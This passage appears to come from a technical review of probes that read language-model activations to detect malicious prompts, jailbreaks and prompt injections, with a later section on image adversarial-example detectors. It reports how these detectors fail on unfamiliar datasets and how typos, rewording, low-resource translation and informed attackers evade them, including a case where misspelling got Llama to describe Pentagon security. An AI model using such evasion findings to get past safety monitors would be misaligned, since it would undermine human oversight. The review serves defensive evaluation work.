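| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points (one point is 0.01 AUROC), although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. With Llama, the detector ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in about 1 in 11 pairs, compared with 1 in 250 under the random split. The gaps for the other three models may be slightly too small, because Fomin chose their layers and token positions using scores on the left-out datasets.

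Performance varied widely across datasets. With Llama and a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, but 42.8% of HarmBench. With Qwen-3.5-2B, it caught none of InjecAgent. Fomin also compared accuracy on six datasets' official test sets with accuracy when the whole dataset was excluded from training. Excluding the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in one case and 25.4 in another.

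This variation makes it hard to predict performance on a new source from the average. Fomin's 95% interval for the Llama AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, is narrow because there were many prompts, and it doesn't account for the small number of sources. Within individual datasets that contain both classes, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The AUROC on a new source is likely to fall somewhere in that wider range.

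David and colleagues extended the test to 29 datasets and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Their linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks from sources in its training data, but an average of only 38.9% in the seven left-out datasets that contain both attacks and benign inputs, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset.

False alarm rates can be just as extreme. At a fixed threshold, the same probe flagged 99.6% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. Four other, more complex probes each flagged at least 97%. The training data included two sets of attacks on tool-using agents, one entirely malicious and the other 99% malicious, so the probes may have learned to treat tool calls as a sign of an attack. One other set of harmless tool calls remained in the training data, but it evidently wasn't enough to prevent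 these false alarms.

### Dataset shortcuts

To test how easily a detector could recognise a prompt's source, Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from using Llama's activations. With the last layer's activations, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It was right 96.6% of the time with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which converts each activation vector into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

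Some features are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label only because of the particular datasets in the training set. Fomin looked for them by comparing each feature's weight in the full detector with its weight after leaving out each dataset:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with every dataset)

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out of training has a retention of 0.05. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The Llama count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

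Removing the 14 shortcut features in Llama lowered the average AUROC by only 0.001, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Other features seem to carry much of the same information. Similarly, if a classifier can identify the dataset, a shortcut is available, but the detector doesn't necessarily use it.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, points |
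| --- | --- |
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by about 0.02 points. Fomin infers that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that indicate malice.

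When every example in a dataset is malicious, any sign of malice also helps to identify the dataset, so erasing information about the dataset's identity also erases useful evidence of malice. It may be more productive to change the data, for instance by adding harmless emails and tool outputs in the same format as the malicious ones.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) offers some evidence that part of the signal does transfer. Probes that detect deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nearly matched probes trained on the new data when they used only 8 to 15 well-chosen principal components of the activations. However, choosing the components required labels from the new data, and a builder won't have such labels for an unknown attack.

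### Comparison with guard models

A probe's performance can drop sharply on new sources and still be at least as good as that of the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe with two guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and with Llama-3.1-8B itself when asked for a verdict. The figures below are TPRs, with the probe's threshold set to match each alternative's FPR on harmless datasets. For each dataset, Fomin tested a probe trained without it.

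| FPR | Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in documents | Password extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
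| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At the two higher FPRs, the probe led its competitors on injections by 33 and 58 points. Llama Guard's low score on injections is unsurprising because it was trained mainly to recognise harmful requests, where it easily beat the probe. The comparison at an FPR of 0.4% is the most relevant one for a service with very few attacks. At that rate, the probe lost to the much smaller Prompt Guard 2 on everything except harmful requests.

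Llama's performance when asked directly depends heavily on the wording of the question. In a separate test of four wordings, Llama caught between 11% and 93% of injections, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. In an accompanying blog post, also called *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin's team concludes that the probe raises too many false alarms to work alone and should be one stage of a larger system.

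### Why the two studies differ in severity

Wang and colleagues describe a near-total failure, while Fomin's headline is a drop from 0.996 to 0.912. Much of the difference comes from the training data. Both studies tested detectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AdvBench and HarmBench at a fixed threshold, so the TPRs are roughly comparable:

| Training data | AdvBench | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
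| ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca (Wang and colleagues) | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca (Wang and colleagues) | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| All datasets except the one tested (Fomin) | 90.8% | 42.8% |

A detector trained on one malicious source and one harmless source can use any difference between them. With many sources, fewer superficial differences correlate with the labels. Fomin's detector also benefited from training on data similar to the test data, since HarmBench was in the training set when AdvBench was left out, and vice versa. When Fomin left out both, the detection rate on their prompts fell from about 70% to 45%.

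Even a leave-one-dataset-out test can be too easy if the held-out dataset is closely related to the training datasets. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) held out each of ten jailbreak methods in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and probes often did worse than chance.

The choice of metric accounts for some of the remaining difference. Suppose a detector gives a new source's malicious prompts scores of 0.40 and 0.45 and its harmless prompts 0.10 and 0.20. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the malicious prompts. Scores do shift like this between sources. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets.

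These shifts also affect an AUROC that pools several datasets, because it compares scores from differently trained detectors. In David and colleagues' tests, one neural-network probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within the left-out datasets but only 0.747 when they pooled the scores.

### Asking the base model to classify the prompt

Base models can often recognise a malicious prompt when asked, so a builder might ask the model whether a prompt is malicious and then read its activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call this prompted probing and found that it needed relatively little training data and generalised well.

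David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the question helps. They added a 29-token instruction after the user's message that told the model to start its response by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the instruction's last token. The software then discards the instruction and lets the model answer the original prompt.

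They used 13 datasets and three base models, and left out one dataset at a time. Nine datasets contain malicious prompts, which they ranked against a shared pool of harmless ones. For comparison, they tried other instructions with the same opening words. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no instruction:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
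| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels A and B, which have no stated meaning, worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude that most of the gain comes from the format of a classification task rather than from the named classes. The result also makes it unlikely that the gain comes merely from the word "malicious" appearing in the instruction.

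The evidence is less clear outside the Llama and Gemma probes that read one token. Qwen's gains were small, perhaps because its AUROCs were already high. Classifying by length hurt performance on Llama, so a classification format isn't always enough to help. For probes that pool many tokens, almost any added text helped. Across four pooling methods on the three models' main layers, the unrelated fact raised the AUROC by about 1.5 points on average, and the malicious-or-benign instruction raised it by about 1.7.

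The instruction's wording matters much more at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 1%, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised Llama's average TPR from about 31% to 51%, while the A-or-B version lowered it to about 23%. On Gemma, both versions raised TPR, by 24 and 18 points respectively. David and Fomin therefore recommend naming the real classes. They also recommend keeping the classes broad, because instructions tailored to one benchmark did worse on other kinds of prompt.

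The researchers also examined Gemma's activations to find out why a classification instruction improved detection on unseen sources. Without the instruction, the directions from harmless to malicious prompts were nearly perpendicular across sources, with an average cosine of 0.18. With it, the average cosine rose to 0.90, so a direction learned from some sources worked better on another. This doesn't explain Llama's gain, which was just as large even though its directions were already similar across sources without the instruction.

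All of these datasets consist of chat-style prompts. The study didn't test on tool calls or long conversations, where David and colleagues' probes made some of their worst errors.

### A procedure for builders

These results suggest the following test for a new detector:

1. Collect harmless and malicious examples in each format the detector will meet. If the attacks include poisoned emails and tool outputs, the harmless data should include ordinary emails and tool outputs.
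2. Remove duplicates across datasets, and group datasets that share authors, templates or a type of attack. Fomin found that 10.5% of the collection consisted of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless.
3. Set one group aside before making any choices. Include some harmless data from an unfamiliar source, since a familiar pool of harmless prompts makes the ranking easier.
4. Use the remaining groups to standardise the activations, choose the layer and pooling method, and set the threshold. Compare the options by leaving out one of these remaining groups at a time, so that the choice favours detectors that transfer.
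5. Run the finished detector once on the group set aside. Record the TPR and FPR at the existing threshold, along with the AUROC. Then reset the threshold using separate harmless prompts from the new source and measure the TPR again. If it recovers, the builder can handle similar sources by recalibrating. If it stays low, the detector needs different training data or a different design.
6. Put a word-count classifier through the same steps. A probe that can't beat it on unfamiliar sources isn't worth the trouble of reading activations.
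7. Test the detector on harmless prompts with alarming words and on malicious prompts rewritten in the style of harmless ones.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for every group and report each result, including the worst. When estimating uncertainty, treat the number of groups as the sample size, because ten thousand prompts from one source reveal little about the next source.

The builder can then train the final detector on all the groups. Whenever a new kind of attack or harmless traffic appears, the builder should test the detector on it before adding it to the training data, because it will no longer be an unfamiliar source afterward.

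## Typing errors and the reliability of the detector

A detector can fail on messages from familiar sources just because they were typed carelessly. Language models usually cope with misspellings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) traced this ability partly to units in the early and late layers that rely on neighbouring text and units in the middle layers that use wider context. However, David and colleagues showed in *Latent Undertow* that probes on the same models' activations can be much more fragile.

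### How far a typo moves the activations

David and colleagues took 100 ordinary prompts and replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They compared the activation vector at the misspelled token with the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the vector's length hardly changed, but its direction turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer.

The disturbance fades quickly over the following tokens. About ten tokens later, the rotation is less than 15% of its size at the typo. The effect on a probe that reads only the last token of the user's message therefore depends heavily on where the error is. These are the rotations at that last token in Llama:

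| Change | Distance from the last token | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Question mark replaced by a full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by a slash | 1 token | 26.4° |
| A different prompt | – | 34.6° |

Replacing the final question mark with a slash rotates the activation about three-quarters as far as switching to a different prompt does. When a message contains several errors, their effects add up at the tokens that follow.

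A short calculation limits how much a rotation can change a linear probe's score. If a vector of length R turns by an angle θ without changing length, its tip moves a straight-line distance of

2R sin(θ/2)

Rotating an activation vector of length R by 50° moves its tip by 0.85R, while rotating it by 4.7° moves the tip by only 0.08R. The score changes by at most this distance times ||w||, the length of the probe's weight vector. With R = 10 and ||w|| = 1, the score could change by up to 8.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A malicious prompt that scores 2 above the threshold could therefore fall below it after the 50° rotation, but not after the 4.7° one.

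An activation's movement changes the score most when it is parallel to w, the detector's weight vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a movement of the same size in a random direction typically changes the score by about 1/64 as much. A large rotation of the activation can therefore leave the score almost unchanged, and only testing can show how often such rotations matter.

The models often understand a message even when typing errors have moved its activations a long way. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama guessed that the user meant France and answered Paris, although the last token's activation had turned by 44.2°. David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 594 pairs of replies from the three models, where each pair had one reply to a clean prompt and one to the same prompt with errors. Claude judged that the model had understood both prompts as the same request in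 94.6% of pairs.

### Three errors per message

The main test used a linear probe that detects malicious prompts from activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. David and colleagues trained it on clean messages from 29 datasets, then added up to five errors to each test message. They replaced a final question mark with a full stop, mistyped a letter in the last word and another a few words earlier, capitalised a letter too early, and added or removed a final full stop. Some of these changes are only possible in messages with particular punctuation, so they altered an average of 3.3 characters per message.

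| | Clean messages | Messages with errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| TPR at an FPR of 5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 97.4% | 85.4% |

At the stricter threshold, the probe missed 146 of every 1,000 malicious messages instead of 26. Recalibration can't recover this loss, because the 85.4% detection rate is already based on a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1% on messages with errors.

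The AUROC barely fell because most scores hardly moved. The median change for malicious messages was about zero, but one in twenty lost at least 0.49 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1. An average over all messages can easily hide such cases, so *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) recommends comparing a probe's verdicts example by example. That study examined the tiny numerical differences caused by running a model with another batch size or precision. For probes that read the prompt, these differences changed fewer than one verdict in a thousand, so typing errors disturb the scores far more than ordinary computing noise does.

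David and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that read the same token. The network lost 12.5 percentage points of TPR, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe. A more flexible boundary didn't help, which suggests that the problem is which token the detector reads.

The test is harsher than normal typing in that it puts most of the errors close to the token the probe reads. David and colleagues don't claim that the combination matches how people type. They cite an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. If 40% of malicious messages had errors as damaging as these, the overall TPR would be roughly 92.6%. The true drop in TPR is probably smaller, since many errors occur earlier in the message.

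### Pooling, training on errors and reading later

The three remedies are to read more tokens, train the probe on messages with errors, or move the readout position away from the user's text. David and colleagues tried all three against errors near the end of the message. They also tested the pooled probes with a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. The table gives the fall in TPR at an FPR of 1%, in percentage points:

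| Detector | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear probe, mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, mean over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention probe, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax probe, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Linear probe trained on messages with errors | 3.7 | not tested |
| Linear probe after an added suffix | 0.6 | not tested |

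Pooling works well when the errors are in one place. Suppose every token in a 200-token message scores 2, and a typo lowers the scores of ten tokens by 3 each. The mean falls by only 0.15. If errors in every second word lower all 200 scores by 3, the mean falls to −1, however long the message is. Scores from attention and maximum pooling fall less because these methods can still give more weight to any tokens that remain suspicious.

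Averaging alone can't explain the neural network's loss of 16.8 points, because taking the mean of the last 16 tokens lost only 4.5. The network transforms each token's activations before averaging them, and it may work poorly on misspelled tokens that weren't in its training data.

Errors in every second word also affect the base model more than errors near the end do. Replies to the clean and altered prompts were equivalent in 50% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the type of prompt, compared with 82% to 96% for errors near the end. In one example, Llama refused to help someone break into the Pentagon, but when half the words were misspelled, it described the building's security measures in general terms. For messages this badly typed, the model's own refusals don't reliably make up for what a pooled probe misses.

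David and colleagues added one to four randomly chosen kinds of error to each training message. This raised the TPR on messages with errors from 85.4% to 93.8% without hurting performance on clean messages. The TPR was still lower than on clean messages, even for single errors of kinds the probe had trained on. The builder also has to guess which errors users will make.

The probe can avoid that guess by reading the last token of a short suffix, which the software adds after the user's message and then discards, as with the classification instructions that David and Fomin later tested. If the suffix is about 30 tokens long, most of the disturbance from a typo has faded by its last token. Discarding the suffix takes little computation because the software stores each token's intermediate results in a key-value cache and can generate the reply from those already stored for the original message.

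The probe retrained at the new position caught 99.3% of clean malicious messages and 98.7% of those with typing errors. Even the second figure is higher than the original probe's rate on clean messages. The suffix worked best in a separate system message. Placing it inside the user's message left about twice as much rotation at the readout position.

This suffix is meant to put distance between the typo and the probe, so it doesn't have to name a category the way the text in Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing does.

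The extra computation is small but not always negligible. The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds for one request at a time on an A100 graphics processor. With 32 requests at once, it added 71 milliseconds (35%) to the 201 milliseconds needed for messages of about 75 tokens. The increase was 3% for messages of about 1,530 tokens.

### The suffix on unfamiliar sources

Most of these results come from datasets that the probe was also trained on. On the seven left-out datasets that contain both classes, the suffix raised the average TPR on clean messages from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typing errors lowered the average TPR by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 points without it, so the suffix no longer reduced the loss caused by errors. It still gave a higher TPR on messages with errors, about 43% compared with 35%.

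The small average loss without the suffix is also misleading because it includes datasets where the probe detected almost nothing even without typing errors, so the TPR could not fall much. On a set of jailbreaks where the probe detected 82.4% of clean examples, typing errors cut the TPR by 11.2 points, almost as much as on familiar data.

A neutral suffix can make detection worse. David and Fomin found that an instruction to read the message carefully helped Llama's probe on some unfamiliar datasets, but cut its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63 on Mosscap, a collection of prompt injections. They used suffixes on three model families but didn't repeat the typing-error test. The evidence that a suffix protects a probe from typos therefore comes from one layer of one model. Anyone building a detector should test the chosen suffix on several unfamiliar sources, with and without typing errors.

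### Lost information or a badly placed probe

The suffix works on familiar data because the evidence of malice is still available at later tokens. Other properties may be harder to recover. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied probes that separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation, and trained new probes on the altered text. The new probes' AUROC still fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Unfamiliarity with the alterations can't explain this, so training on errors would not fully repair such a probe.

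These probes read the last token of each statement, so errors close to it could account for part of the fall. However, the models also did worse when Haller and colleagues asked them directly whether each statement was true, so at least some of the knowledge had become harder for the models to use. Typing errors may interfere more with judging whether a statement about an obscure event is true than with recognizing a request for malware.

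### Rewording and translation

Studies of rewording report different results, largely because they change the text to different degrees. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" learned from one set of questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions, even when the rewording only substituted words. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers lost only 7.2% on new questions with reworded answers, but the rewording just added openings such as "Simply put" to the same answer, which is a much easier test.

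For translation, the choice of harmless prompts matters most. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested 23 languages and found that a direction learned from widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Khmer. However, the scores were lower in these languages, so a threshold set on the widely used ones could miss harmful prompts. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

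Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this test was too easy because the harmless prompts didn't resemble the harmful ones. They trained probes in English and tested them on machine translations, first with unrelated harmless instructions and then with XSTest's harmless questions, which sound dangerous. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
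| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model showed the same pattern. Poor translation could explain it, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation-quality scores, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, the scores measure overlapping characters, so they might not show that a question about killing a computer process had become one about killing a person.

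The good results in Spanish and Hindi may also overstate how well the probe works. The test prompts were translations of the English prompts it was trained on, so it could have partly recognised individual prompts. A fairer test would keep a prompt and all its translations on the same side of the train-test split and use harmless prompts written by native speakers.

### Noise and blur in images

Distortions that an image detector isn't meant to detect can also make it less accurate. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, trained a linear classifier to recognise AI-generated pictures from the activations of DINOv3, a large vision model. The classifier remained accurate after moderate blur, noise, resizing and JPEG compression. Strong blur or noise made it miss more generated pictures, but it still raised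 almost no false alarms on real ones.

Conversely, a detector of adversarial images could mistake random noise for an attack. The method in *A Few Large Shifts*, for example, sets its threshold using only the scores of harmless images, so the chosen false positive rate applies only to images like those in the calibration set. An operator whose cameras work in poor light should therefore include noisy but harmless images in that set.

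## Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the image detectors described so far were tested against attacks designed to fool only the base model. A real attacker may also try to evade the detector, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests showed how much accuracy even a near-perfect detector can then lose. Gorbett and Blanchard did not run such a test, but they acknowledge that attacks on the features their SVM uses would probably succeed.

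### What the attacker wants and knows

An uninformed attacker looks only for an input that the base model gets wrong, while an informed attacker also needs the detector to pass it. Results against uninformed attackers can overstate how well the detector works, since it may catch their inputs only because nobody tried to evade it.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attackers white-box if they know the whole system, including the base model's weights and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is in between, and might know the network's architecture but not its weights. An ordinary user of a commercial language model is closer to black-box than white-box.

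Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender can still keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A detector's design is a poor secret because the builder has to invent a new one if it leaks. A probe's weights are easier to replace because retraining is quick, but attackers can learn something about them by watching which inputs raise an alarm.

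Testing with an informed attacker is useful even when nobody is likely to attack. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for failures directly.

### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, tried to build a detector that would resist attackers who know about it. They hypothesized that attacks work by producing patterns of activation in the late layers that natural images don't produce. They trained an SVM with an RBF kernel to separate natural images from attacked ones, using activations from a late layer of a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and of VGG19 for ImageNet.

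SafetyNet sorts each activation into one of a few levels and gives the SVM the list of levels, a discrete code, instead of the activations themselves. One threshold gives two levels, and three give four. With thresholds at 0.5, 1 and 2, for example, activations of 0.2, 0.7 and 3.1 become the code (0, 1, 3), and so do activations of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.2.

Lu and colleagues expected this design to resist attack for several reasons. Most attacks follow the gradient, the rate at which a score changes as each pixel changes. A very small change to an image usually leaves every activation at the same level, so the code and the SVM's score don't change and the gradient is zero. Even a change in the code may barely affect the score, because they made the kernel so narrow that a code has almost no similarity to a stored example unless the two nearly match. They also sketched a proof that finding an image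 with a given code is hard in principle, because the images that produce the code can lie in separate regions.

The codes also seemed to help with unfamiliar attacks. Lu and colleagues compared the SVM with an earlier detector, a small neural network that takes the original activations as input. The two did about equally well when trained and tested on the same attack, but the SVM did better when they were trained on one iterative attack and tested on others. Lu and colleagues believe that the codes discard subtle, irrelevant details that would otherwise interfere with classification.

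They then added a second check because the informed attackers' images tended to be classified with low confidence. The system also rejected an image if the second-highest probability was more than a quarter of the highest on CIFAR-10, or more than half on ImageNet. An image with probabilities of 60% for dog and 20% for cat would fail the CIFAR-10 check, since 20 is a third of 60.

The table shows the percentage of informed attackers' images that both fooled the base model and escaped detection:

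| Attack | SVM | SVM and confidence check | Neural network | Neural network and confidence check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, few pixels changed | 19.7% | 9.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small overall change | 18.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 96.2% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet, few pixels changed | 25.2% | 23.2% | 70.5% | 52.6% |
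| ImageNet, small overall change | 26.4% | 15.1% | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | 13.0% | 8.3% | 21.3% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 45.3% | 2.3% | 100% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool, right class pushed out of top five | 30.1% | 15.5% | 42.2% | 22.0% |

On CIFAR-10, 7% to 22% of the attacked images got past the SVM, and 3% to 10% did when the confidence check was added. On ImageNet, 13% to 45% got past the SVM alone, and 2% to 23% got past it with the check. The confidence check by itself rejected 7% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 11% of unattacked ImageNet images. It was very effective against DeepFool on ImageNet, where the top two probabilities were usually close together. It did little against the ImageNet attack that changes few pixels, where predictions had an average confidence of 77%.

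The SVM did better than the neural network on every ImageNet attack. On CIFAR-10, most of its advantage came from DeepFool, and without the confidence check, it did worse than the network on two of the other three attacks.

The low CIFAR-10 figures also partly reflect attacks that failed to fool the base model at all. Lu and colleagues' full breakdown for the SVM alone gives:

| CIFAR-10 attack | Still classified correctly | Misclassified and detected | Misclassified and undetected | Share of misclassified images that escaped |
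| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few pixels changed | 60.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% | 50% |
| Small overall change | 70.4% | 10.9% | 18.7% | 63% |
| Fast gradient sign | 75.2% | 18.0% | 6.9% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 3.7% | 74.2% | 22.0% | 23% |

In the second row, the SVM missed most of the images that fooled the base model. The detector may still have helped stop the other images from fooling the model, because an attacker who also has to avoid detection has less freedom to change the model's answer. But the attacks may also have been weak. The tables don't include the limit on how much each attack could change an image, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

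Lu and colleagues also tried using SafetyNet to prove that a photograph shows a real scene. The camera records a depth map along with the picture, and a classifier checks whether the two match. With no detector, an uninformed attack on the depth map got 32.8% of fakes accepted as real. An SVM on one layer reduced this to 9.9%, about the same as the 9.7% of fakes accepted with no attack. An informed attacker with access to the system's internals got 16.3% accepted, while attackers without access averaged 7.9%. The SVM also rejected 9.4% of genuine scenes that the classifier had accepted.

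### Does hiding the gradient give lasting protection?

Lu and colleagues describe their method as a form of gradient obfuscation and report that it is "quite robust". But hiding the gradient may not be enough to make a detector robust. Suppose a detector flags an image when a certain activation exceeds 2. One version of the detector outputs the activation minus 2, and another outputs only "flag" or "pass". Only the first shows how close an image is to the boundary, but the same images get past both. Carlini and colleagues say of defences in general that masking the gradient can make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the number of harmful changes that exist.

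SafetyNet rounds the activations into codes, which hides the gradient and also changes which images the SVM accepts. The results on unfamiliar attacks suggest that this second effect is a real improvement. But when an attacker's search fails, it is hard to tell whether the detector accepts few adversarial images or the search failed to find the ones it accepts.

The argument that the search is hard in principle has a similar weakness. If matching images lie in separate regions, no standard method is guaranteed to find a match, but an attacker can succeed without that guarantee. Training a neural network is also a search with no guarantee of success, and it usually works.

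Hiding gradients is especially unlikely to give lasting protection, because search methods improve while a deployed detector stays the same. In its review of defences, NIST notes that later evaluations defeated many published detectors. SafetyNet's results are therefore best read as what particular attacks achieved in 2017, and a stronger attack could only raise the percentages.

### Rejecting images unlike any known class

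Unlike SafetyNet, Deep Neural Rejection (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019, *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*) needs no attacked images for training. It builds on a detector from *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* that uses only the last layer's activations. Like Carrara and colleagues, Sotgiu and colleagues argue that this is too late because the activations there already resemble those of the wrong class.

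Their system uses activations from three layers. At each layer, an SVM with an RBF kernel learns to classify objects from normal training images and outputs one score per class. With ten classes, the three SVMs produce 30 scores. A fourth SVM combines these into ten final scores, and the system rejects the image if none of them exceeds a threshold. To avoid overfitting, the fourth SVM trains on scores for images that the first three didn't train on.

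RBF similarity falls with distance, so an image far from every class gets only low scores. If the threshold is 0.4, an image with a top score of 0.9 for "cat" passes, while one with a top score of 0.2 is rejected. The same rule can reject attacked images, unfamiliar objects and badly damaged photographs, though Sotgiu and colleagues tested it only on attacks.

They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of both the base model and the SVMs, and tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They set the threshold to reject 10% of normal images. They counted the defence as successful on an attacked image if the image was either rejected or classified correctly, and plotted the success rate against the size of the change the attacker could make.

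Small changes raised the rejection rate because they moved the images to parts of the activation space far from any class. Larger changes moved the images into regions occupied by the wrong class, where the system could no longer tell them from normal ones. Deep Neural Rejection, which uses three layers, did better than the undefended network and slightly better than the last-layer version. The last-layer version rejected more images at some sizes of change, but Deep Neural Rejection was more often right about the images it accepted.

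Comparing an image with thousands of stored examples is slow. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaces each SVM with a small network that also uses RBF similarities but has a fixed number of reference points. The network needs far fewer reference points than an SVM because it can place them anywhere and give each one its own kernel width, while an SVM's reference points, the support vectors, must be training examples.

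| Detector | Reference points with SVMs | Reference points with FADER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, last layer | 736 | 10 |
| MNIST, three layers | 14,567 | 560 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer | 5,257 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, three layers | 25,555 | 1,000 |

These totals are the sums of the counts for each part of the detector. By these totals, both three-layer detectors use about 26 times fewer points. Crecchi and colleagues report 20 times fewer for MNIST and 28 times fewer for CIFAR-10, apparently because they added incorrectly. Robustness was similar to that of the original detectors. Accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.913 to 0.892 for the three-layer version.

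Crecchi and colleagues tested both attackers who knew about the detector and attackers who didn't. On MNIST, several detectors did better against the uninformed attackers as the changes to the images grew very large, because those images were far from all the training data. Testing only uninformed attackers would have made the detectors seem to cope well with the strongest attacks.

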